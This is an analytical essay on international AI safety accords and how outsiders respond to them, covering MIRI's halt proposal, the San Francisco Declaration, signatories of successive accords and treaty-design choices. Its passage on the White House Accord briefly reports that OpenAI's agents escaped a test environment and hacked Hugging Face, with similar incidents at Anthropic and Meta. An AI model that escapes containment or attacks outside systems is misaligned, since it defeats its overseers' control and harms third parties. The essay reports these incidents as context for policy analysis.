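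The plan needs to cover everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Under the plan in MIRI's post, coalition members would deny outside countries AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and would stop those countries' companies from renting the coalition's chips for prohibited work. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services, partly so that developers with lower safety costs could not undercut members' own developers. Trade sanctions and visa bans could follow. Countries that joined would get benefits, such as access to the coalition's computers.

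A member's citizens also could not fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. MIRI worries that even a few such moves could greatly help a non-member, because few people can advance frontier AI.

The measures against anyone credibly moving towards superintelligence would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling hardware. A small country that refused to sign but never tried to build superintelligence would lose access to chips but would not be attacked. A member that tried to build it would face the same measures as an outsider. A state that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and could still be targeted afterwards.

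International law generally leaves a state free to decide what it sells and to whom, unless it has promised otherwise, for example in a trade agreement. But the United Nations Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a treaty cannot take that protection away from a state that has not joined that treaty.

### The argument for deterrence

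An outsider might drop a project because it expects others to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a general version of this argument. It describes a situation in which any state's attempt to dominate through AI would invite sabotage by its rivals, and compares this to nuclear deterrence. Such deterrence does not require a treaty, although a treaty could clarify what would provoke a response.

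Suppose an outsider values reaching superintelligence at 100 and would lose 20 if others stopped the project. If *q* is the chance that they stop it, the attempt is worth

100 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q*

The outsider goes ahead unless *q*, its chance of losing 20, is above about 83%. If the loss rises to 100, a 50% chance is enough to deter it. But if the outsider comes to believe that success is as likely to bring a catastrophic loss of 100 as a gain of 100, success is worth nothing on average, and even a small chance of losing 20 should stop it. Changing an outsider's view of the danger can therefore deter it more than a fivefold increase in the penalty.

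MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how states deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea is a discouraging example, because it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted crippling sanctions and built the weapons anyway. The repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme is closer to the approach in the halt proposal. Such delays are useful only if the coalition can keep causing them for as long as the halt lasts, which Scher and colleagues say could be decades.

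### Escalation, secrecy, new chips and rival blocs

An attack on a data centre could start a war. MIRI acknowledges that partial adoption calls for more invasive and destabilising countermeasures. In response, it proposes escalating gradually, limiting collateral harm, and bringing the countries with the most chips into the agreement. This is fairly persuasive if the non-signatory is a small state facing both the United States and China, but much less so if it has nuclear weapons and regards its AI programme as essential to its survival.

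The threat of sabotage might even speed up the race. A state that expects to be sabotaged may rush to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it, as MIRI also recognises. If members doubted they could stop that state in time, they might abandon the halt and race too.

Some outsiders would try to hide their projects. To find them, the proposal relies on supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. It also relies on the small number of people with the necessary skills, which Scher and colleagues put at thousands or tens of thousands. Members would accept inspections within 24 hours, but outsiders have not agreed to admit inspectors. A member could secretly move its research to an outsider's territory, which would undermine trust within the coalition even if nobody found proof.

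Better AI methods would make it easier to hide a project. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. The proposal restricts research partly to slow this decline, but a country outside the agreement could continue it. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way.

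A chip ban also gives its target a reason to build its own supply chain. MIRI says that China is trying to copy every step of the existing chain, that progress is slow, and that outsiders' existing chips will wear out. It considers an independent supply chain virtually impossible for outsiders if China, the United States and their close allies are all members. That argument does not apply to a coalition without China, because China could put far more engineers and money into the attempt than a small state could.

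Experience with China so far is hard to interpret. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* reports that the United States began blocking China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and that Chinese developers have made rapid progress since. But it also reports that Chinese companies obtained some of Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the ban. The progress may therefore be better evidence of how leaky the controls were than of what tighter ones would do.

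Outsiders can also form a bloc and retaliate. In the ten-state example, suppose each outsider imposes a loss of 1 on every member. With four members and six outsiders, each member's gain of 2 becomes a loss of 4, so the agreement collapses. The tipping point rises from seven members to eight. The halt proposal tries to avoid this by making the United States and China founding members, which would leave a rival bloc without an obvious leader. But according to the proposal, neither country is yet worried enough to agree.

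### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, an accord on AI supply chains, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. Some reports counted only nine governments. The Financial Times list, as NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains* relayed it, left out Singapore.

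The Declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025. Its founding declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to the technology think tank ITIF (2026).

The text calls for less dependence on risky suppliers and for protecting sensitive technologies from "hostile actors". It also covers infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and data networks. It never mentions China, but the Financial Times, as reported by Mint, said the signatories would draw up a joint list of technologies and supply chains that need more protection from China's influence.

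The Declaration itself sets up working groups but imposes no penalty. The day after the signing, *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, noted that the Declaration had produced neither a common control list nor binding joint limits on exports to China. The American rule on remote access, which BIS released on the day of the signing, puts much more immediate pressure on China.

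Even with penalties, the Declaration would give Chinese developers no reason to build AI more carefully. Under the Montreal Protocol, China could have escaped the CFC import bans by meeting the Protocol's controls. The Declaration has no provisions for testing models or slowing development, and one of its proposed working groups is about adopting AI in key sectors. It might still reduce what Chinese developers can build.

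Signing did not generally protect countries from American pressure, either. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain companies, and makes business harder for Israeli chip designers. All three countries had just signed the Declaration. The United States may have good reasons to worry about smuggling through some of them, but a government deciding whether to join would notice that members and outsiders can face the same controls.

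Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. When Pax Silica began, the State Department had said that it was not meant to isolate any one country.

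Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards, but Guancha reported that some EU states feared the American rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate.

The day after the signing, Mao said Beijing and Washington were still in communication about a meeting between their leaders that week. VOA reported that the two governments planned to discuss how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share testing methods. In September, they had already discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working.

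## What outsiders have done after AI safety accords

The record of what outsiders have done after AI safety accords is short and consists largely of announcements, because the first major accord on frontier AI dates only from November 2023 and most of those that followed are voluntary. The treaties on landmines and nuclear tests, by contrast, had decades to influence the states that stayed out.

| Accord | Date | Signatories | Notable outsiders | What they promised |
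|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and Britain | No country with a leading developer | To identify shared risks from frontier AI and cooperate on research |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu; four more later | DeepSeek, Alibaba | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below a set limit |
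| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | Ten on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the EU; Canada and Japan later | China, India | To keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain | To promote open, inclusive and ethical AI |
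| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | About two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; xAI for one chapter only | Meta, Chinese developers | To document models, respect copyright and manage the most serious risks |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI | February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending states | United States, China | To keep humans responsible for AI weapons and test them properly |
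| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France | To seek mandatory testing before release, shared incident reports and perhaps a new international institution |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI | Microsoft, Chinese developers | To set up internal controls, outside audits and board reviews |
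| Paris Call | November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies | United States, China, Japan, Google, Meta | To build shared evaluations, shutdown mechanisms and incident alerts |

Only the Council of Europe convention is a treaty. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory.

### Who signed the two Paris texts

Press counts of signatories to the February 2025 statement differ because reporters counted different things. The Brussels Times reported 58 countries. Adding the EU and the African Union Commission gives 60, the number of "countries or organizations" in Katz. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reported 61 and called them the first countries to sign, so it may have included a late signature or one of the two organisations.

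The lists of Paris Call signatories probably conflict because the Dutch foreign ministry published the attendance list by mistake. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué named the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone as taking part in the talks. Together with France, the host, these are exactly the nine governments on the Dutch list of signatories. If the ministry did make this mistake, Britain and Sierra Leone took part without signing, as Japan did, and the six names on the Canadian list are correct.

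The wording of the call varies slightly between published versions. The Prime Minister of Canada published one that calls for quick results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also includes verification. A government still reading the text on the day may not have been sure what it would be signing.

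Five of the six governments that signed the Paris Call had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier, in September. The sixth was France, which wrote the Paris Call. Comparing the conduct of signatories with that of outsiders would therefore mostly show which governments were already keen on such agreements.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House Accord and the Paris Call. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed only the White House Accord. So a company that did not sign one accord may have made similar promises in another.

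### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. If this had become an industry-wide norm, companies that never signed should have started publishing frameworks too.

Few companies that had not signed the AI safety commitments at Seoul went on to publish safety frameworks. In December 2025 METR, a research group that tracks these frameworks, listed 12 companies that had published one. Ten had signed at Seoul. The other two, the chip designer Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic, joined the commitments later. Six of the original signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, were not on METR's list.

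Nvidia and Magic fit the idea of a focal point fairly well. A company that wanted to reassure customers about its models could copy a format its competitors had already settled on, and once it had a framework, signing required little more. But the order of events doesn't show that either company got the idea from the accord, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit that an outsider could have copied.

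Chinese developers are the more important case, because they were the least exposed to pressure from Western customers and regulators. Zhipu was the only one to sign at Seoul. Seven months later, in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and be more open about risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with warning levels and "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

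The Seoul commitments are distinctive because they set limits in advance, so the appearance of this feature in Shanghai is better evidence of their influence than a general promise to be careful would have been. The best alternative explanation is Chinese policy. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, and companies that depend on official goodwill had reason to respond. Both explanations could be true, since officials who wanted commitments from Chinese companies could have used the foreign ones as a model.

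DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, about a month after signing the pledge, with a technical paper that contained no safety test results. The company published some that September, when a revised version of the paper appeared in the journal *Nature*. Peer reviewers had asked for more information, which is a more likely cause than the pledge. The Shanghai laboratory published not only its framework but also test results for a range of models.

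This comparison stopped being useful for studying American companies in January 2026, when a California law began requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. A new framework is therefore no longer evidence that its developer felt pressure from the Seoul commitments.

### Meta and xAI after the European code

The EU published its code of practice in July 2025. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, complaining that the copyright chapter was overreach.

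The AI Act still applied to both companies after they stayed out of the code. The European Commission announced that non-signatories would have to show by other means that they met the Act's requirements, and could expect more requests for information. Outsiders had a reason to comply because they wanted access to the European market, and signing the code would only have made their compliance easier to prove.

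xAI's conduct improved soon after it signed. In February 2025 it had published a draft framework, which it promised to revise within three months. It missed that deadline, and in July it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, for which researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. It signed the safety chapter on 31 July. On 20 August it published a finished framework and a report on Grok 4's safety tests.

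The gap of three weeks is short enough to make pressure from the EU a reasonable explanation. But the AI Act's duties for new models took effect on 2 August whether or not a company had signed. xAI was also six months late with the framework it had promised at Seoul, and the criticism in July may have been enough to embarrass it into publishing. The documents don't show which of these explanations is right. In each case, xAI was responding to other people's demands, and its managers need not have become more worried about AI.

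The code had no visible effect on Meta, which refused to sign it. Meta's existing framework, published in February 2025 to meet its Seoul promise, remained in place. Under that framework, the company would stop developing a system that posed a critical risk it could not reduce.

In September 2026 Meta accepted outside scrutiny by signing the White House Accord. When the six companies met American officials on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Meta thus seems to have objected in 2025 more to European rules than to outside checks on its work. It may instead still dislike being checked but find it harder to refuse its own government. Either way, its refusal in 2025 did not mean that it would never accept an outside auditor.

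### Britain after the 2025 Paris statement

A spokesperson said Britain did not sign because the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The spokesperson added that the government agreed with much of the text. Britain signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity the same day.

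The criticism of the text was fair. In the copy published in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, the paragraph on trust and safety commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments companies made there, and promises more work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. It contains no new limit or test for frontier models, so a government could sign without changing how it handled them.

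Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on threats such as AI-assisted chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This matches the reason Britain gave in Paris for not signing the statement, which suggests that the reason was sincere. It does not suggest that the statement influenced Britain, because three days is too little time to plan such a change. The refusal and the new name probably both came from an earlier government decision.

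Britain stayed out again in September 2026. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported that the prime minister preferred to develop AI safety standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. After the November talks, his office repeated in *PM call with President Macron of France* that Britain would advance work on international standards in 2027. The proposed Manchester compact would result from that work.

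Britain has signed the accord it hosted at Bletchley, stayed out of two that others led, apparently stayed out of a third, and announced one of its own. None of the usual mechanisms explains this well, since Britain's beliefs about the danger are close to those of the signatories, and signing a voluntary text would hardly have put British developers at a disadvantage. The explanation may simply be that a government that writes an accord gets to choose the terms and take the credit.

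France behaved in a similar way. ChannelNews noted on 24 September that France had not signed the Call for Control, and suggested that it might want to launch a text rather than sign one. Less than seven weeks later, Macron hosted the Paris Call. The Paris Call credits the Call for Control with helping to lay the groundwork. The most visible effect of France staying out was a second accord on nearly the same subject, though France may also have learned something from the first.

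### The United States after the 2025 Paris statement

The American reasons for not signing are less certain, because the government had not explained its decision when HRD reported on the summit. According to CSIS, officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In his speech at the summit, Vice President Vance also expressed a general dislike of regulation. Concern about falling behind a rival is a poor explanation for the refusal, since the statement restrained nobody and China signed it.

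In June 2025 the US Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's technical work changed less than the administration's language, and it continued to test frontier models, including DeepSeek's.

The United States also used its turn as G20 host to promote a different norm. In September 2026, nineteen months after it refused the Paris statement, the group's innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The G20 includes France and India, which co-hosted the Paris summit. The ministers adopted a statement that new regulation should focus on what existing frameworks cannot handle, the news agency Jiji Press reported in *ＡＩ開発規制を抑制*. A separate document on AI called for limiting new rules to filling gaps and for policies that encourage private investment.

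A powerful outsider can organise a competing agreement and invite the signatories to join it. The experiments on norms did not test this kind of influence, because their dissenters could only disagree or set a bad example.

Yet by the end of that month the administration had moved towards restraint, signing the White House Accord with six companies on 29 September. Eight days earlier, the leaders behind the Call for Control had asked companies to accept independent evaluation, similar to the outside audits in the Accord. The Call and the Accord could easily be responses to the same events, which is a more convincing explanation than the Call leading to the Accord. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI software site Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes that incident, similar ones at Anthropic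 and Meta, and a series of public warnings from AI researchers and executives in September.

American officials also had China in mind. According to The Straits Times, senior officials from the two countries met on 20 September, the day before the Call appeared, and promised further talks on AI safety. The two governments most able to affect the Call's goal were therefore already talking to each other when 20 other countries asked for an international process.

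### Why the United States stopped endorsing military AI texts

The Netherlands held the first international summit on responsible military AI in February 2023, and the United States and China both endorsed its call to action. The United States also launched its own declaration there, which more than 50 states eventually supported. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the summit in A Coruña in February 2026, the number of endorsing states fell to 35, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

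The fear of rivals that officials cited at A Coruña fits the incentive models but does not explain why the United States stayed out then and not in 2024. The United States endorsed the 2024 blueprint even though China did not, so China's absence alone was not enough to keep the Americans out.

The American government changed between the two summits. The previous administration had endorsed a text that China rejected. Before the A Coruña summit, the Trump administration had already refused the Paris statement, a civilian text that China signed. Rivalry with China may have made the decision in A Coruña easier, but the change of administration accounts for more of the pattern.

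The fall from about 60 endorsements to 35 is harder to interpret. Some governments may have followed the American example, as we would expect from the experiments on open dissent. Others may have objected to the new declaration, which was somewhat more specific than the 2024 blueprint. We can't tell these reasons apart from the list of endorsers, and governments that endorsed the blueprint but not the declaration rarely explained why.

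There is little sign that signing or not signing the accords changed American military conduct. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, dates from 2012, long before the first summit and the texts the United States endorsed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the military's adoption of AI in January 2026, a month before the United States stayed out of the A Coruña text.

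### The governments that joined the November talks

If the Dutch list records attendance, the United States, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part in the talks of 9 November 2026 without signing the Paris Call. Sierra Leone has no large AI developer, so its signature would have made little difference to frontier safety.

Japan gave the clearest explanation for not signing. Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara said that the government had decided not to sign, according to Sada El-Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. He said it did not want to prejudge an approach, and he also cited the short notice. France had sent notice of the meeting only in the second half of the previous week, as Jiji Press reported in *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け*. That left several ministries a few days, including a weekend, to clear a text on loss of control, liability and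 whistleblowers.

Short notice would explain why Japan abstained even if it had no disagreement. Other possible reasons are its alliance with the United States and its attachment to the Hiroshima AI Process, an AI governance framework it launched through the G7 in 2023. According to ASCII.jp, Takaichi told the meeting that she would urge other countries to make practical use of that process and that Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon. The Paris Call names the Hiroshima process among the efforts it builds on, so Japan is less likely to have objected on principle. Japan was not avoiding AI accords in general, since it signed the American-led supply-chain pact on 15 November, less than a week after abstaining.

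These explanations lead to different predictions. If time was the problem, Japan should sign within months, since the Call remains open. If Japan is waiting for the United States, it will stay out as long as the Americans do. If it wants to lead, it will put its effort into the summit and perhaps present a text there.

Takaichi's presence at the meeting is weak evidence that she felt pressure to be seen supporting AI safety. Jiji Press notes that she had faced criticism at home for missing a late-evening video conference of G7 leaders on 2 October. The Paris talks began at 10 p.m. Tokyo time, and the earlier criticism gave her a reason to attend whatever the subject.

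She promised to work with other countries on assessing risks and sharing information, which is much of what the Paris Call asks of governments. Japan's review of its AI law, which took full effect in September 2025, began before the meeting, so the Call cannot have prompted it. A month after the meeting, Japan had still responded only with statements.

The United States has done more, though mainly because of its own accord. Stanciuc reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris talks. On 3 December the White House announced dates for the companies that had signed the Accord. They agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to announce by then how they would monitor their models, including whether the models gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have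 an independent board committee review compliance by then.

The Paris Call addresses similar issues but sets no dates. So by December, the firmest timetable for companies came from a government that had refused to sign in Paris. Google and Meta, both outside the Paris Call, are on that timetable too. The Call may have encouraged American officials to be more specific, since they had just heard other governments discuss the same problems, but the promises came first, in September. Evidence of what the companies actually do will start to appear only when the deadlines pass, and an auditor hired by a company may find less than one appointed by a regulator.

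### How developers respond to one another

Governments take months to respond to an accord, but in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators almost immediately. Anthropic's promise was in effect an agreement with one member, and OpenAI, the most important outsider, joined it.

This resembles the reciprocity in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, where players tended to copy their opponent's last move. OpenAI may instead have been trying not to look worse than its rival. The promise was also less of a burden to each company once both had made it, because neither would be the only one with outside observers watching its research.

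But OpenAI already had a strong reason to accept more scrutiny, since its agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier. It might have announced something similar that autumn without Anthropic's example. The sign of Anthropic's influence is the specific measure they share, evaluators with access like that of employees, much as thresholds were in the Shanghai framework.

Companies had not given evaluators the full access they promised, according to thezvi. If one company finds that another is withholding access, it can do the same without looking worse. Matching promises therefore depend on how well each company can see what the other is doing. Amodei made a related point about states in an address to the UN Security Council later that month. ChannelNews quotes him as asking for systems that would let governments verify whether others were keeping their commitments.

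Making a safety commitment depend on competitors' actions can also weaken it. Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures were not adequate. In February 2026, it replaced that commitment with a policy under which, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar but smaller change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

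Both changes let outsiders affect whether a signatory holds back. Suppose a developer with no safety framework comes within a month of catching up to Anthropic. Under the new policy this could remove the pause altogether, whereas under the 2023 policy it would not have affected whether Anthropic paused. The outsider could have this effect just by moving fast, without objecting to anything or even knowing about the policy.

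In the ten-state example, a promise that depended on others' restraint was harder to exploit and could hold a coalition together. A coalition member who will end its restraint if others end theirs threatens them with the loss of something they value. Anthropic's condition works differently because a rival that is catching up may not value Anthropic's pause, or may value it only as a chance to overtake, so losing the pause would not punish that rival.

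Anthropic's stated concern about competitors fits the incentive models, in which a developer loses more by holding back as its lead shrinks. Critics offer a commercial explanation. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* describes a statement, led by the Center and signed by more than 1,000 people, that accuses Anthropic of watering down its safety commitments while racing towards superintelligence. The statement came out the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion. The policy had changed nine months earlier, but an unconditional promise to stop work would have been awkward for a company hoping to attract investors at any time in the year before the sale.

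It is hard to say how much Anthropic's conduct changed with the policy, because it had not announced any pause in training under the old policy. The new condition may be easier to test. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic has claimed that its faster development is "strengthening our leadership position". If its lead becomes significant, Anthropic can no longer cite its competitors as the reason for not pausing.

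## Designing an agreement with its outsiders in mind

Negotiators decide how many states must join for an agreement to take effect, what members must do, what information is published and how the agreement ends. Each decision changes what an outsider gains, believes or expects. Most of the evidence comes from models, laboratory games and treaties on other subjects, so applying it to AI requires inference.

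### Deep or broad, and whom to recruit first

An agreement could ask a lot of a few states or a little of many. In the ten-state example, four states that hold back fully produce a total gain of 80. If all ten held back 40% as much, at 40% of the sacrifice, the total would also be 80, or 8 per state. But if the others carried on, a state that left would save 4 and lose only 1.2. Asking for less therefore doesn't by itself stop free riding. It helps if the first steps require unusually little sacrifice, as when two weeks of outside testing fit into the time a developer already spends preparing a launch.

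In the Magdeburg experiment, halving the required contribution attracted no extra members, which gives little support to the idea that less demanding terms increase membership. Signing an undemanding agreement is also weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. Still, if one accident anywhere could harm everyone, a demanding agreement that leaves out a capable developer may fail to prevent it.

One compromise is to start with a broad agreement and deepen it later. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review a proposal for a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols. Its proponents want the convention to list those protocols and set dates for negotiating them, so that it doesn't stay vague. The 1985 ozone convention worked roughly this way. It set no binding limits on emissions, but the Montreal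 Protocol added them two years later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for this approach and would impose limits immediately, then decide later when to lift them.

An agreement could first recruit the leading developers and their governments. They know most about the danger, so their signatures would be the strongest evidence of it, and they also give up the most by signing. It could instead start with the nearest followers, whose progress could prompt the leaders to withdraw. Countries that control inputs, such as the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines, could put outsiders at a disadvantage before any leader had committed, but their own companies would lose sales.

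A limit on training should probably start with the United States and China together, since Scher et al. and Scholefield et al. both consider the two indispensable. The drawback is that the founders get to write the rules. The halt proposed by Scher et al. gives control to an executive council that at first has only these two members, and a government that distrusts both may see little reason to join. An agreement on how to report incidents doesn't have to start with these two, because a few willing countries can begin without giving a rival any advantage.

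### A minimum number of members

A treaty can specify that its duties begin only once enough states have ratified it, so that the first states to ratify are not bound almost alone while they wait for others.

A minimum membership rule can also hold a larger group together. In the ten-state example, suppose restraint stops whenever membership falls below seven. With exactly seven members, each earns 11, and any member that left would end the agreement and earn nothing. The total gain across all ten states is 140, compared with 80 for the stable coalition of four. A minimum of ten would raise it to 200.

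But a high minimum makes failure more likely. Suppose all ten governments sign and each parliament has an independent 90% chance of approving. All ten approve only 35% of the time, while at least seven approve almost 99% of the time. The average gain is about 70 with a minimum of ten and nearly 180 with a minimum of seven. The drawback of the lower minimum is that a government that expects the other nine to ratify can stay out without preventing the agreement from taking effect.

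The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect after five ratifications, three of them by members of the Council, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). That rule suits a convention on human rights, but in a treaty on frontier AI it could let five governments without a leading developer bring the duties into force. A better rule might be based on capacity, as the Montreal Protocol's was on a share of world consumption. For example, duties could begin once the ratifying countries held 80% of the computing power used for frontier training.

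Naming the states that must join before a treaty takes effect is riskier, because each of them can then block it, including any that want it to fail. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed states, and 30 years later it is still not in force.

### Promises that wait for other promises

Developers can make a similar arrangement without a treaty. A developer might make a conditional commitment to delay its next model if at least three of its four main rivals do the same. The promise is safe to make, but no one will delay if everyone waits for someone else to go first.

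An assurance contract is a way out of that wait. In its familiar form, supporters of a film pay into a fund that releases the money only if it reaches $20,000 by a deadline, and otherwise refunds everyone. Cashman (2026), in *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, adapts the idea to signatures, for people who fear punishment if they speak up alone. Applied to AI developers, it might work like this:

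1. The drafters fix the text of the pledge, the list of developers who may sign, the number of signatures it needs and a deadline.
2. Each willing developer sends its signature privately to a custodian, with permission to publish it only if enough others sign.
3. The custodian counts the signatures and tells nobody who has signed, including the other signers.
4. If there are enough, the custodian publishes them all at once and the pledge takes effect.
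5. If the deadline passes first, the custodian destroys them, and nobody learns who was willing.

Cashman's example shows why the secrecy can matter. One person has publicly signed a letter criticising an employer. Four others would sign if the letter carried enough names, counting their own. The first needs two names, the second needs three, and the last two need five each. The first two sign openly, which brings the total to three. Neither of the last two will sign openly, because each would be only the fourth name. A custodian who holds both of their signatures can publish them together and bring the total to five. Someone who needed six names could then sign openly.

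The theory assumes that people care how many others will join them. Cashman cites an experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026) that supports this. University students voted on a controversial question about college sports, and their willingness to have their votes revealed depended on how many others agreed with them.

September's events suggest which promises need a custodian. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. They needed no custodian, perhaps because the endorsements did not bind them to anything. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement. According to Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the companies could in theory slow down at any time,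 but their proposals depend on mutual collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation.

An assurance contract solves less for AI developers than for employees. The employees have done what they set out to do once their letter is published, but a developer that signs must then hold its model back for months, and somebody has to check that it does. With only five possible signers, rivals could often guess who had signed, and a leak would be hard to prevent. If too few signed, outsiders would have no evidence that anyone was worried. Competition law may also restrict what rival companies can agree about when to release their products.

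### Joining in part

A government that objects to one clause may be willing to accept the rest. An agreement could let it attend meetings as an observer, or adopt the clause on incident reports without the one on inspections. The Council of Europe's convention lets its parties choose how to deal with the private sector, and xAI signed only one chapter of the European code.

Letting states join part of an agreement makes an outsider's position easier to interpret. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister supported closer exchanges on risk assessment while stressing that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. If the Paris Call had let governments adopt single clauses, Japan might have signed up to those exchanges, though this is a guess, and the short notice could still have prevented it.

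Outsiders will tend to adopt only the clauses that suit them. A developer might use the reporting format and advertise itself as a participant, but ignore any delay the agreement requires. An agreement could require outsiders to accept a minimum set of clauses together, for example by giving incident warnings only to states that report their own incidents. Letting observers study the signatories' testing methods without accepting any tests themselves would create a further problem.

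### Naming those who declined

Organisers may hope to embarrass a government by publishing its refusal to sign, but the press often publishes it anyway. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, an article on the September call for control of frontier AI, named France as a non-signatory in its headline. France launched its own text within weeks, though nobody has shown that the publicity prompted it.

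Naming the governments that have not signed helps most when there are few of them. A lone holdout among twenty governments looks out of step, but if twelve are listed, a thirteenth can see that it would be far from alone. The experiments on dissent also suggest this, since visible refusals made it easier for others to refuse.

Listing every absent government as having "declined" would also make abstainers look like opponents. It would be safer to publish only the names of the signatories and let each absent government state its own position. A government that refused to sign could use its statement to campaign against the agreement, but it can do that anyway.

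### Benefits that only members get

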